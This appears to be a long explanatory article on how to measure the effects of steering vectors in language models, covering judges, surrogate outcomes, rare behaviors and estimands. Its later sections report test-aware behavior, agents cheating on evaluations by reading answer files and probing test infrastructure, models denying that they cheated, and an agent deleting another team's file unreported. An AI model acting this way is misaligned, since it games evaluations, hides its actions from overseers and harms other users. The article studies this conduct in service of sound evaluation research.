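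The hallucination vectors worked on a different multiple-choice test but not in free text, which suggests that the format of the test mattered more than its topic. Raj's free-text results are less certain than the multiple-choice ones because no one compared the judge's ratings with human ratings. Raj also had to drop 12 of 288 sets of replies because each had at least one reply in which the model never stopped writing, a side effect that can't show up in an A/B score.

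### Scoring replies that another model wrote

Pres and colleagues had warned about this in 2024. They proposed four requirements for a test of steering:

- It should use open-ended prompts, similar to those on which people will use the vector.
- It should take into account the probabilities of the model's tokens, since a single sampled reply can hide a large change.
- Its scores should be comparable across behaviors.
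- It should compare the steered model with a baseline, such as the unsteered model.

Their argument for open-ended prompts rests on an example with a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it. They instructed Llama 2 7B never to let its user change it, added the vector, and asked whether the model would authorize a change to a more formal tone. The model chose to authorize the change when given options A and B, but without the options it replied that it could not change its tone "without proper authorization". The example has one sampled reply per format, so it shows that the two formats can produce conflicting answers but not how often they do.

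For their own test, they used 50 open-ended prompts per behavior. GPT-4 wrote two replies to each prompt, one that matched the behavior and one that opposed it. They measured, on a normalized scale, how much steering raised the model's log-likelihood of the matching replies and lowered its log-likelihood of the opposing ones. The table covers the quarter of replies for which the unsteered model's preferences most needed changing. The first vector comes from inference-time intervention (ITI), which edits selected attention heads, and the others come from CAA.

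| Vector | Rise in matching replies | Fall in opposing replies |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (ITI) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Hallucination, subtracted | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Hallucination, added | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Myopia | −0.02 | 0.05 |

Pres and colleagues conclude that some vectors are less effective than earlier reports suggested. The myopia vector widened the gap between the two kinds of reply by 0.03 but made both less likely, a drop that their two columns show and a single difference would hide. With only 50 prompts and no confidence intervals, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little.

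This test is closer to free text than an A/B score is, but it still produces a readout. It measures the likelihood the model assigns to replies that GPT-4 wrote, which the model might never write itself. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, the test doesn't fully meet their first requirement. They consider the problem less serious because they compare likelihoods before and after steering, which removes any constant error. The comparison doesn't remove the error that arises if steering changes the likelihood of GPT-4's wording without changing what the model would say in its own words.

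### When both tests favor the same method

Im and Li's results give more support to multiple-choice tests. They compared CAA with three other ways of computing a vector from the same pairs of activations. One finds the direction in which the activations vary most, another does the same for the differences between paired activations, and the third uses the weights of a classifier trained to separate matching from opposing examples. CAA came first for all seven behaviors on multiple-choice questions. When GPT-4 rated free text, CAA came first for four behaviors and second to the classifier for the other three. A researcher who picked a method by its multiple-choice results would therefore usually have picked a good one for free text.

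But Im and Li built new vectors for free text, using questions followed by written-out answers without letters. Their results support the CAA recipe but don't show whether a particular vector's A/B score predicts its effect on replies. The method that did better on multiple choice could also have a much weaker effect in free text. For corrigibility, CAA led the classifier on multiple choice, with an average probability of 86% for the intended answer against 79%. In free text, the difference between adding and subtracting the vector was 2.28 points out of 10 for CAA and 7.58 for the classifier.

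The multiple-choice results did not predict which behaviors CAA could change most in free text. For refusal, the multiple-choice probability differed by 64 percentage points between adding and subtracting the vector, the widest range of the seven behaviors, but the judge's score for the free-text replies differed by only 0.4 points. One-boxing, a choice in a decision puzzle about a predictor, had the narrowest probability range, 33 percentage points, but the largest difference in scores, 2.66 points. Across all seven behaviors, the rank correlation between the two ranges is about −0.46. Seven behaviors are too few to distinguish this correlation from zero, and it is partly due to scores near the ends of the judge's scale, as with refusal.

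### Thresholds and discrimination

Even when steering changes the replies as intended, it may only change how readily a model does something, without making it better at telling when it should. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two. Let H be the share of cases in which the model acts when it should, and F the share in which it acts when it shouldn't. Then

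d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The value d′ measures discrimination, or how well the model tells the two kinds of case apart. The value c measures its threshold for acting, and a higher c means that it acts less readily.

Suppose "acting" means agreeing with the user. An unsteered model agrees with 84% of correct claims and 50% of false ones. When steered with a vector against sycophancy, it agrees with 50% of correct claims and 16% of false ones.

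| Model | Agrees with correct claims | Agrees with false claims | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 |
| Steered | 50% | 16% | 1 | +0.5 |

A test with only false claims would show a large improvement, from 50% to 16%. But the steered model is no better at telling correct claims from false ones. If half of all claims are correct, it responds correctly 67% of the time, the same as before. The same can happen with logits. A vector that lowers the A/B logit difference by 2 on every question improves the average score by 2, but it leaves the questions in the same order, so the score separates correct from false claims no better than it did.

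Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, measured both quantities for a model's decision to use a tool. They wrote questions in which the right answer depends on the situation, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. They found a direction in the activations that separated a model's Yes answers from its No answers. They then added this direction to five open models on another test, When2Call, where calling a software tool was right in half of 600 examples. Mistral Small 24B changed the most, from calling a tool in 37% of examples to 55%. Its threshold c fell from 0.39 to −0.13, but its accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points. In all five models, accuracy changed by less than four points.

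Discrimination stayed stable partly because Dong and colleagues only considered steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value. Better evidence comes from a second experiment, in which they trained four models to imitate their own steered copies and tested them on six benchmarks not used in the training. The threshold moved toward acting in all 23 model-benchmark combinations that they scored. On five of the benchmarks they could also compute a measure of discrimination that doesn't depend on the threshold, and it barely changed. Discrimination could improve, at least on their own questions. When they trained the same models on the correct answers instead, accuracy on held-out questions rose by 17 to 24 points.

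Whether a lower threshold helps depends on the model's initial threshold. Steering toward action lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of case, in 12 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark. Dong and colleagues also compared steering with adding a constant to the score of one answer token, after choosing the best setting for each on 50 labeled examples. Adding the constant, which doesn't require access to the model's internal activations, did as well as steering in 19 of 20 comparisons.

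A shift toward acting can be partly a preference for a word. When Dong and colleagues asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant acting, most of the shift the models had learned by imitation changed sign. Gao and colleagues found the same kind of problem with letters, also because one answer had always stood for one meaning. The preference explained only part of the effect. Dong and colleagues trained two of the models to imitate a copy with a raised score for "Yes". On two benchmarks without Yes or No answers, these versions moved less toward acting than versions trained to imitate a steered copy.

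Gao and colleagues ran a related check on NormBank by adding the same vector to both prompts in a pair, such as the engineer and the chef cooking on the boat. If steering improved discrimination, the model should more often have scored "expected" higher for the chef than for the engineer. With the original letters, the model did so 1.5 percentage points less often with this vector than with random vectors.

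## Measuring the behavior itself

Letting the model write freely removes the problems with answer letters, but a count of a behavior in free text can still be a surrogate for what the model does for its users. The count comes from a limited number of replies to test prompts, usually labeled by an LLM judge, and it can give the wrong direction for an intervention's effect.

### A judge that is less accurate on steered text

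A judge that gives yes-or-no labels can make two kinds of error. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of replies with the behavior that it labels correctly, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of replies without the behavior that it labels correctly. If p is the true rate of the behavior, then

judged rate = Se · p + (1 − Sp) · (1 − p)

Suppose a steering vector lowers the true rate of flattery from 40% to 35%. The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 with and without the vector, but its specificity falls from 0.9 on normal replies to 0.7 on steered ones, perhaps because steering makes the wording odd.

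| Replies | True rate | Flattering and flagged | Not flattering but flagged | Judged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 40% | 36% | 6% | 42% |
| Steered | 35% | 31.5% | 19.5% | 51% |

The vector reduces flattery by 5 percentage points, but the judged rate rises by 9. Schultzberg gives a general formula for this error, with 0 marking values without the intervention and 1 marking values with it:

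judged change = (Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1) · true change + (Se₁ − Se₀) · p₁ − (Sp₁ − Sp₀) · (1 − p₁)

In the example, this is 0.8 × (−5) + 0 + 0.2 × 65 = +9 points. If the judge were equally accurate on both kinds of reply, only the first term would remain, and the judged change would be −4 points, which is too small but has the right sign.

A much smaller difference in accuracy can be enough. In Schultzberg's example, a change to a product raises the share of good replies from 63% to 65%. The judge has a specificity of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.90, but its sensitivity drops to 0.87 on replies from the new version. As a result, the share it judges good falls by 0.25 percentage points. Judging more replies makes this wrong estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. Schultzberg's decision rule doesn't correct it either, because the rule removes only random noise.

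If people label a random sample of replies from each condition, the team can correct the judge's scores by subtracting its average error, which is 2 points without the vector and 16 points with it. But this takes many labels. With 100 labeled replies from the steered model, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 4.5 points, even if the judge has scored millions of others. The 100 human labels alone would give a standard error of 4.8 points, so adding the judge barely improves precision. With 1,600 labels from each condition, the standard error of the difference between conditions is about 1.4 points, which is small enough to detect a 5-point drop.

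### How well judges agree with people

People agree with LLM judges at high rates when the label is concrete. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it token by token. People agreed with the paper's LLM judge on 99% of sentiment labels and 97% of topic labels, but on only 73% of fluency ratings. They were checking labels the judge had already given, which probably raised all three figures.

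Judges also do well at telling successful steering from broken text. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), a judge that sorted replies into normal, on-target and corrupted matched human labels 94% of the time. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, on 600 steered replies with similar labels.

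Subtler questions are harder to judge. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) used an LLM judge to decide which of two replies put more emphasis on a given value. Agreement between the judge and people had a kappa of 0.51, and agreement between different LLM judges had a kappa of only 0.39.

Agreement among judges can also depend on the intervention. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, had three LLMs score the same replies. Their agreement over all methods of changing the model's behavior was 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. But on Gemma 2 2B it ranged from 0.83 for one training method to 0.33 for another, whose replies may have expressed the intended concept less obviously. One judge was also consistently more lenient than the others, for example on replies produced by prompting. These differences make it unsafe to assume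 that a judge's errors are equally common under every intervention, although agreement among judges isn't the same as accuracy.

An overall accuracy figure would not reveal the problem in the flattery example. That judge labels 90% of unsteered replies and 77% of steered ones correctly, or about 84% of all replies, which is in line with published results. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports 82% agreement between judges and people on 200 steered replies and describes the judges as reliable. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports 90% precision, meaning that a human annotator judged one in ten of the effects the judge identified to be absent. Its researchers also read the steered replies themselves for the kinds of effect their conclusions depended on.

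Some judges' scores are themselves readouts. *Genesis Steering* (2026) uses Gemma 2 27B to label replies as refusals or not, without having it write anything. The paper gives the model a reply and a list of lettered options, then adds up the probability of each letter as the next token. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, use GPT-4.1's next-token probabilities to compute scores from 0 to 100. They discard a score if the numbers' combined probability is below 25%, which guards against the problem Guo and colleagues found, where a model is about to write something other than a permitted answer.

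### Behaviors too rare to count

Even with a perfect judge, a small sample can miss a rare behavior. Suppose a vector raises the rate of a dangerous reply from one in a million to one in ten thousand. Over 100,000 queries, the expected number of cases rises from 0.1 to 10, so the increase would be hard to miss. Over 1,000 queries, it rises from 0.001 to 0.1, and a test with the vector has about a 90% chance of finding no cases. In a service that answers 100 million queries, the vector would raise the expected number of cases from 100 to 10,000.

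If researchers see no cases of the behavior in N queries, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 3/N. For 1,000 queries, that limit is 0.3%, which is 30 times the rate with the vector.

Next-token probabilities are more useful here than counts, because they give the probability of a particular dangerous reply even if the model never writes it. If the vector makes that reply 100 times as likely, its log-probability rises by 4.6, which researchers can measure on a single prompt. But the same dangerous advice can be worded in thousands of ways. The vector might make one wording more likely and the others less likely, so the probability of one wording is again a surrogate for the behavior.

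Importance sampling can include other wordings. Researchers sample replies from a version of the model that shows the behavior often, such as one steered toward it. They judge whether each reply shows the behavior, then weight it by its probability under the model they want to study, divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. The weighted average estimates the true rate if the sampled version can produce every reply that shows the behavior. For long replies, however, a few samples tend to have very large weights, which makes the estimate very noisy.

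Queries also differ in how likely they are to produce the behavior, and a model in public use will receive more unusual queries than any test contains. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to estimate how high the probability will be for the worst of these queries. For each test query, researchers measure the probability P that the model shows the behavior, and convert it to a score:

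score = −log(−log P)

For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises at the high end. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The highest score among n queries is the one that about 1 in n queries exceeds, so the extended line predicts the highest score for larger n. A straight line in these units means each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log P by the same factor.

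Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behavior. The table shows the forecast for two slopes of the line.

| Number of queries | Worst query if the factor is 0.8 | Worst query if the factor is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 63,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 6,900 | 1 in 870 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 110 |

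A small difference in the slope becomes a tenfold difference at a million queries. The line depends on only ten scores, so another set of test queries could give a noticeably different forecast. The test may also be too small to show how the distribution behaves at its extreme. Both limitations matter more when researchers compare forecasts with and without a vector, since each forecast has its own error. The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, so it would not predict the effect of users who deliberately search for a query that works.

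### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently because it takes a conversation for a test. If q is the share of test conversations that the model recognizes as tests, then

measured rate = q · (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − q) · (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations it takes for tests and 6% of those it takes for real. If it recognizes 80% of tests, the measured rate is 2%. A vector that did nothing except raise recognition to 95% would lower the measured rate to 1.25%. Misbehavior would seem to have fallen by more than a third, but users would still see a rate of 6% in conversations the model takes for real.

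Anthropic investigated this possibility in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. In the model's system card, which describes its safety tests, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes said it thought it was being tested. Researchers found internal representations related to this suspicion, steered against them, and counted how often the model took harmful actions in invented scenarios that gave it a reason to. The unsteered model almost never did so, but when steered against some of these representations, it did so in a small minority of runs.

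This suggests that the low rate without steering came partly from the model recognizing the tests. But the vectors may also have weakened something else, such as the model's caution or its understanding of the scenario. A comparison with random vectors of the same size can rule out a general disturbance as the explanation, but not the possibility that the steering vectors combine suspicion of tests with caution about harm.

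Counting harmful actions was better than counting remarks about tests, because what a model says about being tested is only a surrogate for whether it recognizes the test. A vector could stop the model from mentioning its suspicion without removing the suspicion. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment with a planted expert opinion, models often followed the expert but rarely mentioned the expert in their explanations. Models can also misreport what they have done. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

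Recognition of a test is in turn only a surrogate for how the model behaves in real use, which is the outcome that matters. Even if a vector removed all of the model's suspicion that it was being tested, the model could still behave differently in real use than in the test, for example because real tasks are longer or give it different tools.

### Damage that looks like success

A vector can also lower the rate of a behavior by damaging the replies. Suppose a model flatters its user in 40 of 100 replies, and a strong vector turns a random 30 of them into gibberish. About 28 flattering replies remain, so the rate falls from 40% to 28%, although no flattering reply has become honest. Counting only the 70 readable replies corrects the error in this case, since 28 of 70 is still 40%.

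But leaving out the gibberish doesn't work if the vector mainly damages replies that would have been flattering. Suppose 40 of 100 replies are flattering without the vector, and the vector turns 20 of those into gibberish and changes nothing else. The share of readable replies that are flattering then falls from 40% to 25%, even though no reply became honest. Medical trials have a similar problem when a drug kills patients who would otherwise have had a stroke, since the drug can then appear to prevent strokes. With a language model, researchers can compare the replies to each prompt with and without the vector, and count separately how many went from flattering to honest and how many went from flattering to gibberish.

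For other behaviors, damage can raise the score and make a vector seem to work. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* gives an example of steering replies to contain emojis. One steered reply starts to define machine learning, then keeps repeating a symbol. A judge that checked only for emojis would count it as a success, which is why the study has a separate label for too much steering. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, warn that a judge can mistake nonsense for hallucination. They considered a combination of layer and strength only if about nine in ten replies were at least somewhat fluent. The same mistake could help explain why judged hallucination rose in Raj's experiment whether Raj added or subtracted the vector.

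Bas and Novak measured the damage from steering for 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from punctuation habits to deception. As they increased the steering strength, scores for the behavior rose and then fell, while relevance and coherence declined throughout. Over all trials, relevance averaged 44.0 out of 100 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models that they prompted to adopt the behavior. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. These averages probably overstate the damage at a sensible strength, because the trials included very strong steering.

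Steering scored slightly higher than prompting the same model on harmful behaviors such as deception and sycophancy (71.3 against 69.4). Its advantage was among the largest for hallucination, at more than 60 points. Bas and Novak conclude that such failures are easy to amplify through a model's activations. But steering also made replies much less coherent and relevant, and the judge may have counted some of that damage as hallucination. Bas and Novak acknowledge the related problem that a judge may score exaggerated versions of a trait higher than realistic ones.

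The broadest comparison so far comes from Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, who introduced a set of 15 measures called SteerScope. One is the strength of the intended concept in free text, which a judge scores from 0 to 2. Eleven others cover side effects:

- **Language:** fluency.
- **Abilities:** staying on topic, following precise instructions, general knowledge, language understanding and mathematics.
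- **Safety and reliability:** two measures of social bias, truthfulness, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

The last three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how much training data a method needs, and how much the result depends on which examples researchers use.

They tested 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, most of them with 500 concepts. The main baseline was a prompt, written by another language model, that told Gemma to include the concept. Gemma expressed the concept more strongly with some steering methods than with this prompt, but those methods all had larger side effects on average. On the 9B model, for example, a learned method called A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 points but worsened the eleven side-effect measures by an average of 12% of their ranges.

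The average gives each side effect equal weight, which is arbitrary, so Yang, Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. When every set of weights was equally likely, prompting remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of cases on both models, meaning that no other setting had both a stronger concept and smaller side effects. When the weights were concentrated on a few measures, that share fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one. A team that cares about only one or two side effects could therefore have a good reason to choose steering.

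A test in five languages shows how much a concept score can leave out. The researchers steered Gemma 2 2B on the same instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives changes from the unsteered model. Relevance is also scored from 0 to 2. HyperSteer uses a separate network to produce vectors from a description of the concept, and DiffMean, much like CAA, uses the difference between average activations.

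| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

DiffMean's replies lose more than twice as much relevance in other languages as in English, and their loss of fluency rises from 0.26 to 0.58. DiffMean would seem to work equally well in every language if it were judged by the concept score alone.

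To combine concept, relevance and fluency in one number, SteerScope follows an earlier benchmark, AxBench, and takes their harmonic mean:

overall score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

The overall score is zero if any of its three components is zero. A fluent reply that is full of the concept but ignores the question scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33 out of 2. A strong concept therefore can't make up for a useless reply, but the score doesn't measure other side effects. A-PSR beat prompting on the overall score but lost its advantage when the researchers also counted those side effects.

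SteerScope's results have their own measurement problems. In an AxBench study with five people, the same kind of judge correlated at 0.58 with human ratings, about as well as the people correlated with one another (0.57). Five of the eleven side-effect measures are also readouts, because SteerScope scored those tests from the logits of the listed answers. A model could still choose the right option on a knowledge test after losing the ability to explain the answer in readable text. Single-layer methods always used layer 20, which is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model and halfway through the larger one, so some of them might do better at a different layer.

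### Counting how often agents cheat

Task success can also hide what a model did. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a test of 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, in which researchers individually audited 1,518 runs. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating included looking up published solutions and reading the answer from the test's own files. A detailed instruction not to cheat, with a warning that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test's infrastructure, so counting only web searches would have exaggerated how well the instruction worked.

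The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

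According to Faisal, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

This is much closer to the target outcome than a logit or a multiple-choice answer. Anyone can check whether the file still exists, but deciding whether deleting it was cheating requires a rule. The average can also hide differences between scenarios. A rate of 0.8% could mean that an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. The difference matters a great deal to a company whose tasks resemble that one scenario. An agent might also cheat less in the scenarios than in real work if it recognized them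 as tests.

The cheating rate is the target outcome for a claim about these 25 scenarios. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the broader interpretation that cheating on such tasks is a warning about settings where more is at stake. For that claim, the rate is a surrogate. Comparing the 20 models can't validate the surrogate, because the models differ in many ways besides how often they cheat, much as heart patients with more extra beats differed from those with fewer. Researchers would need to test whether changes to a model that reduce cheating in the scenarios also reduce harmful conduct when the stakes are high.

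## Choosing and reporting outcome measures

An agent that rarely cheats on ordinary tasks may still cheat when more is at stake, so a claim about its high-stakes behavior needs separate evidence. For a similar reason, drug regulators accept a surrogate only for a stated context of use, meaning a particular purpose, group of patients and class of treatments.

### How medicine limits a surrogate

The FDA's table of surrogates lists each one with the disease, the patients and the way the drug works. The agency still decides case by case whether to accept a listed surrogate for a new drug. According to the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, a validated surrogate needs a clear mechanistic rationale and strong clinical data, while a reasonably likely surrogate has a strong rationale but not yet enough clinical data.

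The A/B logit difference is still only a candidate surrogate. A context of use might be ranking contrastive vectors, added at one layer of an open chat model, by how much they reduce flattery in English conversations. Evidence for that use would not cover ablations, other languages, or other behaviors such as deception.

Since 2022, the FDA has been able to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval based on a surrogate reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 cancer drug uses that the FDA had granted accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. After a median of 6.3 years, 29 (63%) had regular approval, 10 no longer had approval and 7 were still pending. But confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer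 or had a better quality of life for only 20 (43%) of the 46 uses. The FDA often accepted another surrogate as confirmation, such as the time until the cancer progressed.

Regulators accept the risk of relying on surrogate outcomes because seriously ill patients may not be able to wait years for a trial. That reason rarely applies to researchers who steer a model.

### The five parts of an estimand

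Before researchers choose a measure, they have to define the estimand, a precise description of the effect that the study is meant to estimate. ICH E9(R1), a 2019 guideline from the international body that harmonizes rules for drug trials, divides an estimand into five parts. The table lists these parts for the vector against sycophancy.

| Part | Meaning | Sycophancy example |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | What researchers compare | The vector at layer 14 and strength 1.5, against no vector, with the same decoding settings |
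| Population | Whom the claim covers | English conversations with one model in which users share their opinions or work |
| Variable | What researchers record for each case | Whether the complete reply flatters the user |
| Intercurrent events | Later events that affect the outcome or its meaning, and how to treat them | Replies that are unreadable or never stop |
| Summary | How researchers combine the cases | The difference in percentage points between the two conditions |

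Intercurrent events are the easiest part to overlook. In a drug trial, they include patients who stop taking the drug or die before the outcome can occur. In a steering experiment, how researchers treat unreadable replies can determine the result. In the earlier example of 100 replies, 40 of them flattering, a vector turns 20 of the flattering ones into gibberish and changes nothing else.

| How researchers treat gibberish | Without the vector | With the vector |
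|---|---|---|
| Count it as not flattering | 40% | 20% |
| Leave it out | 40% | 25% |
| Count it as a failure, like flattery | 40% | 40% |
| Use only prompts with a readable reply in both conditions | 25% | 25% |

The last two rows show no improvement, which is correct because no reply became honest. Counting gibberish as a failure is what ICH E9(R1) calls a composite strategy. The last row corresponds to its principal stratum strategy, which is practical here because researchers can run each prompt with and without the intervention.

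### Matching the claim to the outcome

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers should also name their estimand and check whether their method can support the claim they make. They use a hierarchy of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and illustrate it with refusal:

- **Association:** if activations at a layer predict whether a model will refuse, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it.
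- **Intervention:** if changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, a researcher can say so for the tested conditions. The result doesn't show that this is the only refusal mechanism or that the effect extends to new jailbreaks.
- **Counterfactual:** a researcher may want to know whether a different activation would have made the model refuse one particular prompt that it answered.

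Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable, because they require a model of what stays fixed when the activation changes. This seems too strict when the claim is only about the activation. The network is a known computation, so under greedy decoding, rerunning the prompt with the edit shows exactly what the model would have written. The objection is more convincing for claims about concepts. A vector meant to reduce sycophancy may also change other things, so its effect doesn't show what the model would have written if only its sycophancy had been reduced.

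To compare researchers' wording with their evidence, Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 classify 186 claims from 50 papers, with human oversight. Depending on the coding rules, 47% to 54% of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supports. Typically, researchers reported a patching result but wrote that a component "encodes" something, or called a set of components "the circuit". When seven models repeated the classification, the share ranged from 34% to 66%. The meaning of these words is also unsettled. Under the coding rules, "encodes" is a counterfactual claim, but in the study's checklist for authors it is a claim of association. The study therefore shows how readers could interpret these sentences, not that the findings are wrong.

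An experiment can also provide the right kind of causal evidence but measure the wrong outcome. Showing that an intervention reduces the A/B logit difference supports a different claim from showing that it reduces flattery.

| Claim | Outcome that can support it |
|---|---|
| A component raises or lowers a token's score | The logit difference or log-odds on the relevant prompts |
| An intervention controls a choice | The option the model picks under stated decoding settings, including after researchers relabel the options |
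| An intervention changes behavior in use | Complete replies to prompts like those users send, together with side effects |
| An intervention makes a model safer | The rate of harm in realistic conditions, including rare cases and situations that the model does not take for tests |

A result for one row can inform the next but doesn't establish it. For example, a vector that doesn't change which option the model picks may still change its free text, as Gao and colleagues' results for sycophancy suggest. A safety claim also depends on how people will use the model. A vector that reduces flattery could make a model safer for someone asking about a risky investment, but less safe for someone who correctly describes a medical emergency and needs the model to agree.

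Joshi and colleagues point out that a steering vector that reliably changes a model's behavior is a way to control the model, but need not correspond to a single concept that the model uses. To support the claim that it does, researchers would need to show, for instance, that the vector has the same effect in other settings and does not affect other concepts.

### Checking a metric once

Researchers who want to rely on a readout can first check it against an outcome closer to behavior, as Busigin and Pinter (2026) did in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, a study of how models put words together from pieces. They took words that a model's vocabulary stores as single tokens and fed them to the model in two parts, such as "po" and "or" for "poor". Their metric, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the activation at the second part and the activation for the whole word, both taken near the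 end of the network. It is 1 if the two activations point in the same direction.

In Llama 2 7B, canonicity predicted behavior well across unmodified runs. The model's most probable next token matched the one for the whole word 78% of the time among the fifth of split words with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time among the lowest fifth. This is only a correlation, so Busigin and Pinter also tested two interventions. They patched activations from a word the model had put together successfully, such as "poor", into one where it had failed, such as "error" split into "err" and "or", and checked whether the model then predicted what would follow "poor". The table shows how much of the gap between the failed and the successful word each patch closed.

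| Patch at layer 1 | Canonicity | Most probable next token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 53% | 42% |
| Attention output from an unrelated word | 8% | 1% |
| MLP output | 52% | 40% |
| MLP output from an unrelated word | 12% | 2% |

The two real patches changed both measures substantially, while the unrelated control patches hardly changed the most probable token. This is much better evidence than the correlation, because it shows that canonicity and the model's predictions change together under intervention.

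Busigin and Pinter describe this as a one-time check and report all their other results in canonicity alone. Those results cover patches to single attention heads, words split into up to six parts, and interventions on eleven other models. The correlation with next-token predictions also held in the other models, though it was noisier in one. But the causal check covers only two patches, on two-part words in one model. It is also less informative about small effects. An unrelated attention output closed 8% of the canonicity gap with almost no change in the top token, so a similarly small effect elsewhere may not change the model's prediction.

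The next token is a reasonable target outcome for a claim about how a model reads a word, but a poor one for a claim about a whole reply. The check also can't cover words with no single-token form, such as many rare names and technical terms, because canonicity is undefined for them. Repeating the check for one intervention of each new kind, and in a few of the other models, would extend the context of use with little extra work.

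### From a claim to a report

The sycophancy team could plan its study as follows, using invented numbers for illustration. The team wants to claim that its vector reduces flattery in ordinary conversations with one model, so it has to measure its primary outcome in free text.

1. **Build the vector.** The team mixes the answer letters evenly in the training questions and checks the vector on relabeled answers, so that it doesn't mainly move the letters.
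2. **Screen with a readout.** It measures the A/B logit difference on 300 questions, in both answer orders, at 8 layers and 4 strengths. That makes 19,200 steered questions, each of which takes one pass through the model. It keeps the five best settings.
3. **Fix the setting on separate data.** It generates 100 free replies with each of the five settings, rejects any setting that often produces unreadable text, and picks the one with the least flattery. It doesn't use these prompts again.
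4. **Name the primary outcome in advance.** This is the share of replies that are flattering or unreadable, on 1,000 new prompts. The team also writes down the decoding settings, the instructions for labeling and the result that would count as success. If the primary outcome shows no effect, it remains primary, as it did in Eftekharizadeh's study.
5. **Compare with matched controls.** The team runs the same prompts with no vector and with 19 random vectors of the same length at the same layer. If its own vector were no better than a random one, it would have a 5% chance of coming first among the 20. Vectors built by the same recipe from shuffled answer labels would be a stricter control.
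6. **Label the replies.** People who don't know which replies come from the steered model label all 2,000 replies from the two main conditions. An LLM judge scores all 20 vectors for the comparison with the random ones.

Suppose the team's vector comes first among the 20, and the results are these:

| Measure | Role | No vector | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B logit difference | Screening | 3.0 | 1.0 |
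| Flattering or unreadable replies | Primary outcome | 48% | 42% |
| Unreadable replies | Side effect | 1% | 3% |
| Agreement with correct statements | Side effect | 90% | 84% |
| Agreement with false statements | Side effect | 40% | 31% |

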